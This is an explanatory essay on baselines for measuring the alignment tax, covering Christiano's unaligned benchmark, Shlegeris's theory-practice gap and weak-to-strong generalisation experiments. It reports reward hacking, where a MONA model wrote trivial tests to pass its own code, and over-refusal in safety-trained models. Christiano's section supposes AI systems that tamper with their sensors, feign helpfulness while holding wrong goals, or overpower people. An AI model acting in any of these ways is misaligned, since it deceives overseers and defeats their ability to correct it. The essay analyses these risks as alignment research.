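# Choosing the baseline for judging whether safe AI training is competitive

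## What it means for safe training to be competitive

Safe training refers to methods developers use to try to make an AI system behave as they intend, such as refusing dangerous requests or doing a task properly instead of only appearing to. A safe training method is competitive if the system it produces is nearly as capable as one built another way and costs little more. That other system, or a score that stands in for it, is the baseline. Two people can read the same results and disagree about whether a method is competitive because they have different baselines in mind.

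### How training works, and why safety might cost capability

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing, and picks up facts, grammar and some ability to reason. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an answer or takes an action and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward comes from people's judgments about which answers are better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

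Safety training usually happens in post-training, the stage after pretraining, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. A growing share of capability work happens there too, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on that year's International AI Safety Report. A developer who changes post-training for safety is therefore changing a stage that also makes the model useful.

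*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the source of the reward the overseer. The overseer judges what the system does during training, and may be a person, another model, or both together. Overseers make mistakes, and a model trained with RL can learn to exploit those mistakes. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. For agents that run code and edit files, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task.

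In one experiment in *MONA*, for example, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary RL, which optimises the total reward over a whole episode, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its observed reward, the score used in training, was high. Its ground-truth score, which came from better tests that the researchers kept out of training, was low.

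Preventing such behaviour, or any other bad behaviour, can make a model less capable because training goals can interfere with each other, an effect that Sun and colleagues study. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's error on some general skill, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the error fastest, and let *s* be the corresponding gradient for a safety objective. A small training step of size η against *s* changes the error on the general skill by about −η(*g*·*s*). If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, *g*·*s* is negative, so the error rises and the model becomes safer but worse at the skill. If they point in broadly the same direction, the model improves at both. Badly chosen data and poorly calibrated refusals can also reduce capability, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that interference explains every loss.

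Some methods, such as MONA, give up some performance by design. MONA trains a model to do well only on its next step, and it accounts for the future through the overseer's opinion of how useful that step will turn out to be. The model then has no incentive to learn long plans that the overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model will also miss very good plans that are incomprehensible to the overseer. They give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, made against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant.

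Making a model safer does not always make it perform worse. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models with and without a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

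### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss an alignment tax, or sometimes a safety tax. In its simplest form:

**alignment tax = baseline's score − safe method's score**

Both scores come from the same test. The tax is positive if the safe method does worse and negative if it does better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, argued that alignment techniques need a low tax because a high one would create an incentive to leave highly capable future systems unaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also argues that a low tax matters for adoption, and it counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the tax.

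Computing the subtraction requires specifying the baseline, the test and the budget. Researchers use quite different baselines. Sun and colleagues formally define the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safe model's score. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts from a model that has already had reasoning training, and sets the tax at zero if safety training causes no drop, so the tax is never negative. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) take a finished, safety-trained model, remove the internal direction associated with refusing, and use the result as the unaligned baseline.

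The choice of baseline can determine whether the measured safety tax, the drop in capability from the baseline to the safety-trained model, is positive or negative. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Qwen-32B-instruct averaged 40.76 per cent on three tests of mathematics and science. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, had turned it into a second model that averaged 63.40 per cent. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples from the SafeChain dataset, and the average fell to 56.31 per cent. The tax is 7.09 percentage points relative to the reasoning model, but −15.55 points relative to the original model. *Safety Tax* reports the first figure, which is reasonable because the aim is to isolate the effect of the safety step. A customer deciding whether to replace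 the original model would care about the second.

The measured loss also depends on the test. The same SafeChain model lost 10 points on competition mathematics (AIME24) and 4.2 on an easier mathematics set (MATH500). Some tests miss the loss altogether. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so they used harmless questions that sound dangerous and had a judge model pick the more helpful of two answers. Outright refusals explained only part of what they found. Even when both versions of a model answered, the judge often preferred the unaligned version's answer, mostly because it was more usable or covered more ground. The same training can also show a tax when measured by refusals but none when measured by the accuracy of the answers given. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, found that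 safety-trained models refused more of the sensitive questions, but average accuracy on the sensitive questions that models did answer rose from about 0.48 for pretrained models to about 0.66 for fully instruction-trained ones.

The budget includes the compute and data for training. It also includes elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and compute that researchers use to draw out what a model can do. Small differences in elicitation can change scores by more than the effect under study. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the formatting of one language test changed scores much more than the safety prompt did. If the baseline gets a week of careful prompting and the safe model gets an afternoon, the gap between them may be due more to the prompting than to safety.

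A low tax also means little if the method has hardly made the model safer. Huang and colleagues measured how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful questions. The rate was 16.7 per cent for the original model, 60.4 for the reasoning model and 30.8 after SafeChain. The SafeChain model, which is 15.55 points ahead of the original, is therefore also less safe. A harsher dataset of flat refusals brought the rate down to 0.8 per cent, but average accuracy fell to 32.49, below every other model in the chain. Yoon and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen3-32B, which appeared to have a low tax in certain languages because its safety mechanisms were failing to engage there. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, addresses this problem by defining the tax as the capability lost when a stated method brings a stated starting model to a stated safety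 target.

### Performance, cost and time

Test scores capture only part of what a safe method costs. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in capability relative to an unaligned baseline. One can also express it as the extra compute that the aligned model needs to catch up.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback.
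- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months. Later models needed about three, since the team could reuse data and code. The performance tax he describes is mixed. InstructGPT got worse on some standard benchmarks for translation and question answering, but people comparing answers to real users' prompts preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

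A safety dataset can impose a higher tax on training time but a lower one on accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on SafeChain took 1.47 times as long as training on flat refusals but reduced accuracy far less. Developers could therefore rank the two datasets differently depending on whether training time or accuracy matters more to them, even before considering which dataset made the model safer.

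In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had already made nearly the same division. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than they do to build or run, and date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later. Which of these matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first system past a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that race, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to create, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price.

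Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A training process is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the AI it produces would serve the purposes for which people want advanced AI. For example, one of the eleven proposals trains an agent by RL in a complex environment that rewards cooperation and honesty. The expense of running such an environment counts against the proposal's training competitiveness, while its performance competitiveness depends on whether the environment can teach all the jobs that people want done.

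In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Kokotajlo's post *three kinds of competitiveness*, Hubinger suggested that his training competitiveness roughly combines Kokotajlo's cost and date, and that his other category, then called objective competitiveness, broadly matches Kokotajlo's performance. Kokotajlo accepted the first pairing, though he noted that training competitiveness would not include the cost of *running* a system. He rejected the second because a system whose objective would make it capable on paper might still do badly in practice if training failed to make it pursue that objective. The definitions also differ in a way that matters for baselines. Kokotajlo's performance-competitiveness compares a system with its rivals, whereas Hubinger's category, as he words it in the overview, depends on whether the system would do what people need, which one could judge without knowing any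 rival's score.

A capability comparison, in which researchers run two systems on the same test, measures Leike's performance tax and Kokotajlo's performance-competitiveness. It is evidence about Hubinger's performance competitiveness to the extent that the test resembles the work the systems would do. It doesn't measure money or delay, except that if both methods get the same compute and the safe one uses half of it for oversight, part of the development cost will show up as a lower score.

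### One safe method and four baselines

Suppose a developer trains a model by a safe method, and it scores 80 on a held-out test, which was not used in training. Trained by an unsafe method instead, the same model scores 95 on the reward it was trained on but only 70 on the held-out test, because it has learned to hack the reward. With a perfect reward, the unsafe method would have produced a model that scored 92 on the held-out test. The developer needs a model that scores 75 on that test.

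| Baseline | Score | Safe method, at 80, is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe method, by its own reward | 95 | 15 behind |
| Unsafe method, on the held-out test | 70 | 10 ahead |
| Unsafe method with a perfect reward | 92 | 12 behind |
| What the job requires | 75 | 5 above the bar |

The 15-point deficit is the weakest of the four results. It compares a held-out score with an observed reward, which come from different tests, so the difference is not an alignment tax as defined above. A reader who sees only the two methods' headline scores could easily mistake it for one.

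The score of 70 comes from a system the developer has built, so it is an achievable baseline, meaning one that existing supervision and compute can produce. It may not be the strongest achievable alternative, which is the best system the developer could build with the supervision, compute and skill available. A week spent repairing the reward might raise the unsafe method's score to 78, which would shrink the safe method's lead, or to 83, which would eliminate it. If the unsafe method is a crude one that any serious proposal should beat, 70 is better described as a floor, and beating it by 10 points is not much of an achievement.

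The ideal ceiling is 92, the score that the same model would reach if its training signal were perfect. Nobody could build that system now, but the 12-point gap shows how much performance remains out of reach. It does not show that the safe method caused the shortfall, because that method also relied on an imperfect overseer, and a perfect one might have raised its score as well.

With the bar at 75, only the safe system is good enough for the job, regardless of what a perfect reward would have achieved. Whether safe training is competitive then depends on whether 75 is the right bar and whether someone else's more capable system can make that bar obsolete.

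Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons should decide whether a method is competitive. Some prefer an idealised baseline, either the ideal ceiling or the unaligned benchmark, which is the most capable system one could train while ignoring safety. An achievable baseline compares a safe method with what a developer could otherwise build today, and can make the method look better than it will once supervision or training improves. There is also a case for using no relative baseline. Kokotajlo gives an example in which a safe scheme performs worse than its rivals, but the gap does no harm because the scheme is already above the threshold that matters. Leike argues that AI systems doing alignment research are not competing in a market, so a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for them.

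## The case for comparing with the most capable unsafe system

Paul Christiano, who researched alignment at OpenAI and then at the Alignment Research Center, explained the idea of an unsafe baseline in his 2018 post *An unaligned benchmark*. He wanted safe systems that could compete with unsafe ones, and found it easier to look for them with a particular unsafe algorithm in mind. He could work out how that algorithm would cause trouble, then try to find a safer variant that was nearly as good. This baseline is idealised, since nobody in 2018 could have built the system with networks as powerful as those he was worried about.

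### The system Christiano describes

The system has three parts, which train in parallel. One is a generative model that predicts what the system will observe next. It learns from the record of the system's actions and observations by raising the probability it assigns to what happened after each action.

A reward function estimates how much people would like a course of events. It learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. People score the sequences that the system currently rates as most promising.

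The last part chooses actions, using a policy that proposes them and a value function that estimates how well things will go from a given point. Christiano trains both with roughly the algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A tree search starts from the policy's proposals and explores many possible continuations. The generative model predicts the consequences of each, and the reward function scores them. The policy then learns to predict the best action the search found, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate of how well things will go. The next search starts from a better policy and so finds better plans. After training, the system still runs this search whenever it has to decide what to do.

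If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the system looks for the actions *a* that maximise

**E[R(a, o)], with o drawn from G(o | a)**

where G is the generative model, *o* is the observations it predicts and R is the learned score. The state of the world does not appear in this expression. The system optimises a prediction of how people would score a prediction of what its sensors will show.

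### Why he thinks it is unsafe

Christiano's first worry is that this is the wrong objective. While the system is weak, people can follow the reasons for its actions and give low scores to any that seem suspicious. As it improves, they will stop understanding many of its actions and will have to score a plan by whether its consequences look good. They could try to judge whether people would remain in control, but Christiano thinks an observer can at best tell whether people *appear* to be in control. Judging the outcome itself would mean evaluating the whole world, far in the future, from a narrow set of observations.

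Either way, Christiano expects that the search will more easily get a high score by controlling the sensors than by improving the world, because sensor readings are much less constrained than the state of the world. Even a system only about as intelligent as a person could do this in ways that are hard to detect, such as by helping an outside attacker corrupt a sensor. The model in *MONA* that learned to write trivial tests for its own code did something similar on a very small scale.

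His second worry is that many of the networks that would do well on the training data would have the wrong goals. Christiano thinks training is more likely to produce a complicated mixture of rules of thumb than an exact understanding of what people want. Further training rewards any network that behaves as if it understood, including one with slightly wrong goals that has learned that appearing helpful is to its advantage. Such a network could behave well until circumstances change. If society depends on many systems like it, they could all fail together.

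The reward function can also be badly wrong about situations that never came up in training. The search will favour those situations if it can reach them, but only a system with a lot of control over its own observations can reach the strangest ones. People can score the bad cases and retrain. If that doesn't work, they can make the observations harder to tamper with. Christiano fears that they would eventually train a system that can control its observations only by physically overpowering people.

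He reached these conclusions by reasoning about the design, and he calls some of them intuitions. Current language models have close counterparts to two of the three parts, since pretraining produces a generative model and RLHF often uses a reward learned from people's judgments. Most do not plan by tree search over a model of the world, so the argument only partly applies to them.

### The argument for matching it

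Christiano thought his research had a chance of producing a system that was nearly as good as the benchmark and did nothing terrible. Researchers would first have to solve several problems, including how to eliminate bad behaviour reliably and how to extend human judgment without much overhead. A much weaker safe system would be easier to build. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he says he is most interested in algorithms that are secure, competitive and scalable, and expects most research programmes to fall short. He would rather people argued against the strong forms of these demands than quietly accepted weaker ones.

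The demand for competitiveness rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Developers choose the more capable system.
2. The unsafe system is open to them.
3. The further a safe system falls short of the unsafe one, the more pressure there is to give up on safety.
4. Therefore, safe methods should aim to be nearly as good as the most capable unsafe system.

The support for the first premise is mainly economic. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* gives competitive economic or political advantage as the main reason to expect people to build highly autonomous AI despite doubts about its goals. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that if nothing else gets things done as efficiently as delegating to AI, people who dislike the overall effect have no good way to opt out. Stopping could then be a very hard coordination problem.

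However, developers and their customers also care about things that capability tests miss. For example, people preferred the small InstructGPT model to GPT-3. An unsafe system that failed in obvious ways would also lose customers. Christiano's benchmark is a more serious competitor because it searches for results that people rate highly, so buyers might not notice its failures. The first premise is therefore most plausible for unsafe systems that seem to work.

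The second premise fails if nobody knows how to build the unsafe system, or if laws or agreements keep developers from using it. In *The theory-practice gap* (2021), Buck Shlegeris thought it more likely than not that someone would deploy advanced AI even without a reliable way to align it. A commenter asked whether "someone" meant that a single deployment could cause disaster, which would be surprising if AI improves gradually. If disaster requires many deployments, the unsafe option has to be open to many developers, and rules that stop most of them would help a great deal.

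A simple model of one developer's choice helps with the third premise. Let B be the capability of the unsafe benchmark, P the capability of the safe system that the developer can build in practice, and *v* the value to the developer of one unit of capability. Let L be the loss that the developer expects to suffer from using the unsafe system, including accidents, legal penalties and damage to its reputation. The developer prefers the unsafe system if

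**v(B − P) > L**

A larger shortfall always makes this more likely, as Christiano claims. But the shortfall only has to be smaller than L/v, not zero, and governments can make that easier by raising L. However, L covers only the part of a catastrophe that falls on the developer, so a developer may find the unsafe system worth using when everyone else would not.

The argument also leaves open how large the shortfall has to be. For some of today's problems it may be small. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated researchers, AI systems that devised post-training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. Public benchmarks can already measure failures of this type, which include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely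 preserving general capability, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on. This is good evidence that safety need not reduce capability much where researchers can measure the failure. It is much weaker evidence about the unsafe system Christiano uses as a benchmark, which is dangerous mainly where people cannot tell a good plan from a bad one.

Some researchers don't think a safe system has to match the benchmark. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cares more about making aligned AI competitive than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does, and MIRI is more willing to settle for a system with very narrow capabilities. One participant in an online debate about the two approaches described his strategy as building the minimum system that could stabilise the world, then using the extra time to decide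 what to do next. Such a system could be far behind the benchmark on most tasks, but it would still have to be good enough at its one job to stop others from using unsafe AI. The strategy therefore works by making the second premise false. Others reply that safe AI only needs to be good at alignment research.

### Two gaps between safe and unsafe systems

Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that current alignment strategies could match the benchmark even in theory. He divides the shortfall into two gaps. Let T be the greatest capability that known alignment strategies could reach in theory, using the same underlying techniques as the benchmark. Then

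**B − P = (B − T) + (T − P)**

The first gap, B − T, is what would remain if researchers carried out the known strategies perfectly. The second, T − P, which Shlegeris calls the theory-practice gap, is what they lose by carrying them out imperfectly. T differs from the score under perfect supervision, because even a perfectly executed strategy may depend on overseers who cannot understand everything.

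Iterated amplification, which Christiano has worked on, shows why T may be lower than B. In one version, a person with help from AI systems, called an amplified human, answers questions, and a new model learns to imitate the answers. The person then uses the new model to answer harder questions, and the process repeats. The model is supposed to stay safe because it only ever learns to imitate people who have trustworthy help. Shlegeris expects this restriction to make the model weaker too. There are probably many concepts that people cannot understand quickly, or at all, and a system trained purely for results could use them.

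He argues that no current proposal explains how to align a system whose plans or reasoning steps amplified humans cannot understand. Tools for inspecting a network's internals have a similar limit. At best, they give the clearest explanation of the network's behaviour that a person could understand. If no such explanation exists, they cannot confirm that the system is aligned, even if it is. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently lose a large range of things the AI could do for them.

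T could be higher than amplified humans alone would allow, because a model that behaves well in cases people can judge may also behave well in cases they cannot. Shlegeris calls this empirical generalisation. He thinks the argument for it is strongest if advanced AI resembles a language model trained on human writing, because such a model might use human-like concepts.

Much of the disagreement about alignment can be described in terms of these gaps. The table shows three views that Shlegeris describes, with invented numbers. B is 100 and P is 40 in every row.

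| View | T | B − T | T − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified humans are as capable as the benchmark | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Good behaviour will mostly generalise | 95 | 5 | 55 |
| Amplified humans are weak and good behaviour will not generalise | 45 | 55 | 5 |

Shlegeris associates the second view with researchers from mainstream machine learning, and the third with a stereotypical MIRI employee. People who hold the second view want to work on practical methods, because they think executing these perfectly would recover 55 of the 60 missing points. People who hold the third view think it would recover only 5, so the field needs new theory. All three groups agree on P, and a test of today's safe systems would not show which view is right.

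Shlegeris put the chance at about 30 per cent that, before AI reaches a broadly human level, researchers will find a scheme that clearly solves most of the problems with current ones. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, gave about a 20 per cent chance of a scheme that closes B − T without relying on empirical generalisation. But Shah was more hopeful about generalisation. If an AI system causes a catastrophe in unfamiliar circumstances, its capabilities must have generalised to them, and whatever made its capabilities generalise might also make its objective generalise. He called a good outcome of this kind plausible, but did not say it was probable. Another commenter worried that nearly all the most valuable things an advanced system could do would be far outside its training.

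Shah also pointed out that the border between the two gaps is fuzzy. Shlegeris puts several different problems into the theory-practice gap. One is that collecting human feedback is tedious and needs quality control. Another is that the best way to build powerful AI might be something like simulated evolution, which would leave no obvious place for a trusted overseer to supply the reward. A third is that some questions about safety may be too hard to compute, such as whether any input would make a system misbehave. For example, a system might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, and no overseer knows how to find those factors.

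Shah would have put the problem of hard computations in the first gap, because no amount of careful execution would remove it. Another commenter would have moved the problem about simulated evolution as well. Suppose T is 70 on Shlegeris's accounting, and 10 points of the theory-practice gap come from hard computations. Moving them lowers T to 60, so B − T grows from 30 to 40 and T − P shrinks from 30 to 20, but the total stays at 60. Where the line between the gaps is drawn therefore doesn't affect whether a safe method is competitive with the benchmark, but it does affect how much of the shortfall we would expect better engineering to remove. Shlegeris grouped the problems this way to make the point that the known strategies might not be good enough even if all of these practical problems went away.

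### Which unsafe system is the benchmark?

The most capable unsafe system could be the best one that anyone might ever build, or it could be the product of one algorithm that a researcher has named. Christiano discussed this in an online exchange with Wei Dai. Christiano had said that he was looking for a way to transform an arbitrary AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work. Dai asked whether he meant a transformation that would turn any AI system into an aligned system that is as efficient as the original. If so, it seemed obvious to Dai that no such transformation exists.

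Christiano replied with a narrower goal. He wanted a general recipe for taking what a particular research programme had produced, such as its hardware, model classes and optimisation algorithms, and turning it into a benign AI that could compete with whatever the programme itself would build. He suspected that such a recipe exists for some programmes and is demonstrably impossible for others.

Christiano also dropped the requirement that the extra work be a fixed amount. Ideally, the extra cost would be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the cost of the programme. Suppose a programme costs *n* and making it safe costs a further *c*(*n*). If *c*(*n*) = *kn*, the cost is linear, and safety adds the same percentage to a programme of any size. If *c*(*n*) = √*n*, safety adds 10 per cent to a programme that costs 100 units but only 1 per cent to one that costs 10,000. Christiano guessed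 that the cost is sublinear, although he found both possibilities quite plausible. Dai was more pessimistic, expecting an aligned AI to be more complex than an unaligned one and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure.

Dai also questioned whether one could treat research programmes separately. Even if two programmes each had a safe counterpart, a developer could combine their results to build an unsafe system that had none. He suggested that a meaningful claim would have to treat the whole world as one research programme. Christiano planned to make the first technique safe, then the second, then the two together, giving priority to the combinations that people seemed likely to use. He admitted that this was unlikely to work without new ideas that apply to many techniques at once.

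Christiano thought that even failing to find a safe counterpart to a programme could be useful, because if he could demonstrate that none exists, he could convince people to treat the programme with care. Dai expected people to assume that some other aligned design could still compete. Christiano answered that they would only need to agree that this programme was dangerous. They could then switch to another or accept that the risk called for other measures.

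Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* sketches a possible safe counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero uses tree search to improve on its current policy, trains the policy to match the improved version, and repeats. Using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a policy aligned. Christiano suggests that letting the policy think for longer might, if it is close enough to aligned to begin with. The safe version would keep AlphaGo Zero's training loop but replace tree search with longer thinking.

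A named algorithm can also be too easy a target. One critic of iterated amplification gave the example of good translation, which relies on skills that are hard to break down into small steps. The critic argued that amplification could be safe if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or match the best existing performance if it used larger ones, but not both. A developer who ignored safety could use the larger pieces and get a better translator. The safe version would then perform worse than a minor variation of its own design, even if it matched AlphaGo Zero's methods. Christiano replied that he was looking for safe counterparts to certain kinds of RL. Copying human expertise raises different problems, and he did not think they all had clean answers.

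The critic's point is strong if the comparison is meant to predict what developers will do, because developers can choose any unsafe method they know of, including a variation on the safe one. A safe method that matches a named algorithm is competitive in Christiano's sense only if that algorithm is close to the best unsafe option developers have.

### Objections to the benchmark

One objection is that the benchmark could be more capable than the safe system overall but less useful for some tasks. By Shlegeris's own definition, one can point the benchmark at some goals and not others. It might be excellent at increasing sales, which are easy to measure, but poor at giving honest advice, because its training rewards advice that people like. Someone who wants honest advice could then be better served by the safe system. However, companies and governments compete over many things that are easy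 to measure, and there the benchmark keeps its full advantage. Even where results are hard to check, buyers may wrongly believe that it is doing the job. The objection is a good reason to estimate B separately for each kind of task, but not to drop the comparison.

A commenter on Shlegeris's post objected to ranking systems by capability at all. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He argued that an unaligned maximiser will always make more paperclips than an aligned one, because the aligned one stops turning the planet into paperclips when people tell it to. The aligned one would win if the ranking were by alignment. He concluded that alignment research has to create the kind of capability gap that Shlegeris wants to close.

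Shlegeris's comparison takes alignment into account, because T and P both describe how capable a system can be while remaining aligned. But the commenter is right that a safe system should not close the whole gap. If the benchmark system gets part of its score by doing things people would forbid, a safe system should not try to match that part, and a fair test would leave it out.

Ranking systems by their safety test scores would not be a simple solution either. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores just by training a larger model on more data, so the ranking would partly measure capability.

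The most practical objection is that nobody can test a hypothetical system. B has no measured value, so no experiment would settle a disagreement about it. This is less of a problem for Christiano, who uses the benchmark to find out how an algorithm goes wrong and whether a safer variant would lose much. He can argue about whether the overhead is linear or sublinear without a score for either system.

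A researcher who wants to measure the gap can train the named algorithm and its safe counterpart with the same compute, at a size that is affordable today, and compare the results. This baseline is achievable, but the comparison may underestimate the gap between larger systems. If Shlegeris is right, the unsafe system's biggest advantage comes from plans that people cannot understand, and a small system is unlikely to produce many of those.

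## The case for comparing with training under perfect supervision

The unaligned benchmark is hard to measure because nobody has built it. It is easier to train two copies of the same model on the same task, one with labels that contain mistakes and the other with correct labels. The second copy's score is the ideal ceiling. The difference between the two scores is the loss due to supervision, which is an alignment tax with the ceiling as the baseline.

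Both baselines are idealised. However, Christiano's unsafe system has only a learned estimate of what people would approve of, not a correct signal, and it may use a different algorithm from the safe system. Researchers who have an answer key can train a ceiling model for an experiment, but a developer without one can't build it for real work. A correct signal also has to respect any limits on how the model reaches its answers, as in a loan-decision experiment in *MONA* where the model was not supposed to use some of the available information.

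### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this comparison into a measure that alignment researchers still use. The team, at OpenAI, was concerned about future models whose work people cannot judge reliably, such as one that writes a million lines of complicated code. People's labels would then contain mistakes, and a model that trained on them might learn to copy the mistakes. The team had no superhuman model to test, so it put a small model in the place of the people and a large model in the place of the superhuman one. The experiment has three steps:

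1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its test score is W.
2. Use the weak supervisor to label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student, and its score is S.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its score, C, is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

**PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)**

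A student that performs as well as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that performs worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

For example, if the supervisor scores 60, the student 84 and the ceiling 90, the student has gained 24 of the 30 points available, so PGR is 0.8. If someone then trains the ceiling model more carefully and it scores 100, the student has gained 24 of 40 points. PGR falls to 0.6, even though the method and the student's answers haven't changed.

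Researchers use a ratio because raw gains can mislead. A skill with a low starting score tends to climb further for the same effort. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a paper on models that learn from their own answers, adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the distance from the starting score to the maximum. A rise from 40 to 70 and a rise from 80 to 90 both close half of the distance to 100, even though the first is three times as large.

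PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 90, a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by about 0.03. If the ceiling is 62, the same error changes it by 0.5.

### What the weak-to-strong experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, and on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. In the third task, which used data from ChatGPT's training, the models had to predict which of two answers people preferred. This task is the closest of the three to alignment work, because RLHF often relies on a model that makes this prediction.

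| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, but above 0.4 for some pairs of similar size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
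| Preferred answers | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so the results would have looked like a clear success if the supervisor's score had been the only baseline. Measured against the ceiling, however, students on the preference task usually missed about nine-tenths of the possible gain. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

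The biggest improvement on the language questions came from changing what the student trained towards. The new target was

**(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer**

where the student's answer is rounded to yes (1) or no (0), and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 0.3 and the student leans towards yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The student can therefore keep its answer when the supervisor disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

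Burns and colleagues also used correct answers to find where students lost accuracy. Students often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point, as judged by the correct answers, raised PGR on the language questions by 0.15 compared with training to the end. This shows how much a better stopping rule might help, although a developer could not use this method because they would not have the correct answers. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) later raised PGR by improving both the weak labels and the questions.

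Students do not always beat their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers when the student's training images differed from the supervisor's. The student did worse than the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

AI agents achieved the highest PGR among these studies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter model on a chat preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

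This was nearly complete recovery on one task, but not all of the agents' ideas worked elsewhere. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding because it relied on the student's own initial guesses, which were much weaker there. Another idea, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, gained only 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the idea cannot work at that scale.

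### Different baselines for safety and capability

The August 2026 study of automated researchers uses a similar ratio, but for reducing bad behaviour instead of learning from weak labels. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, call it the closed fraction:

**closed fraction = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)**

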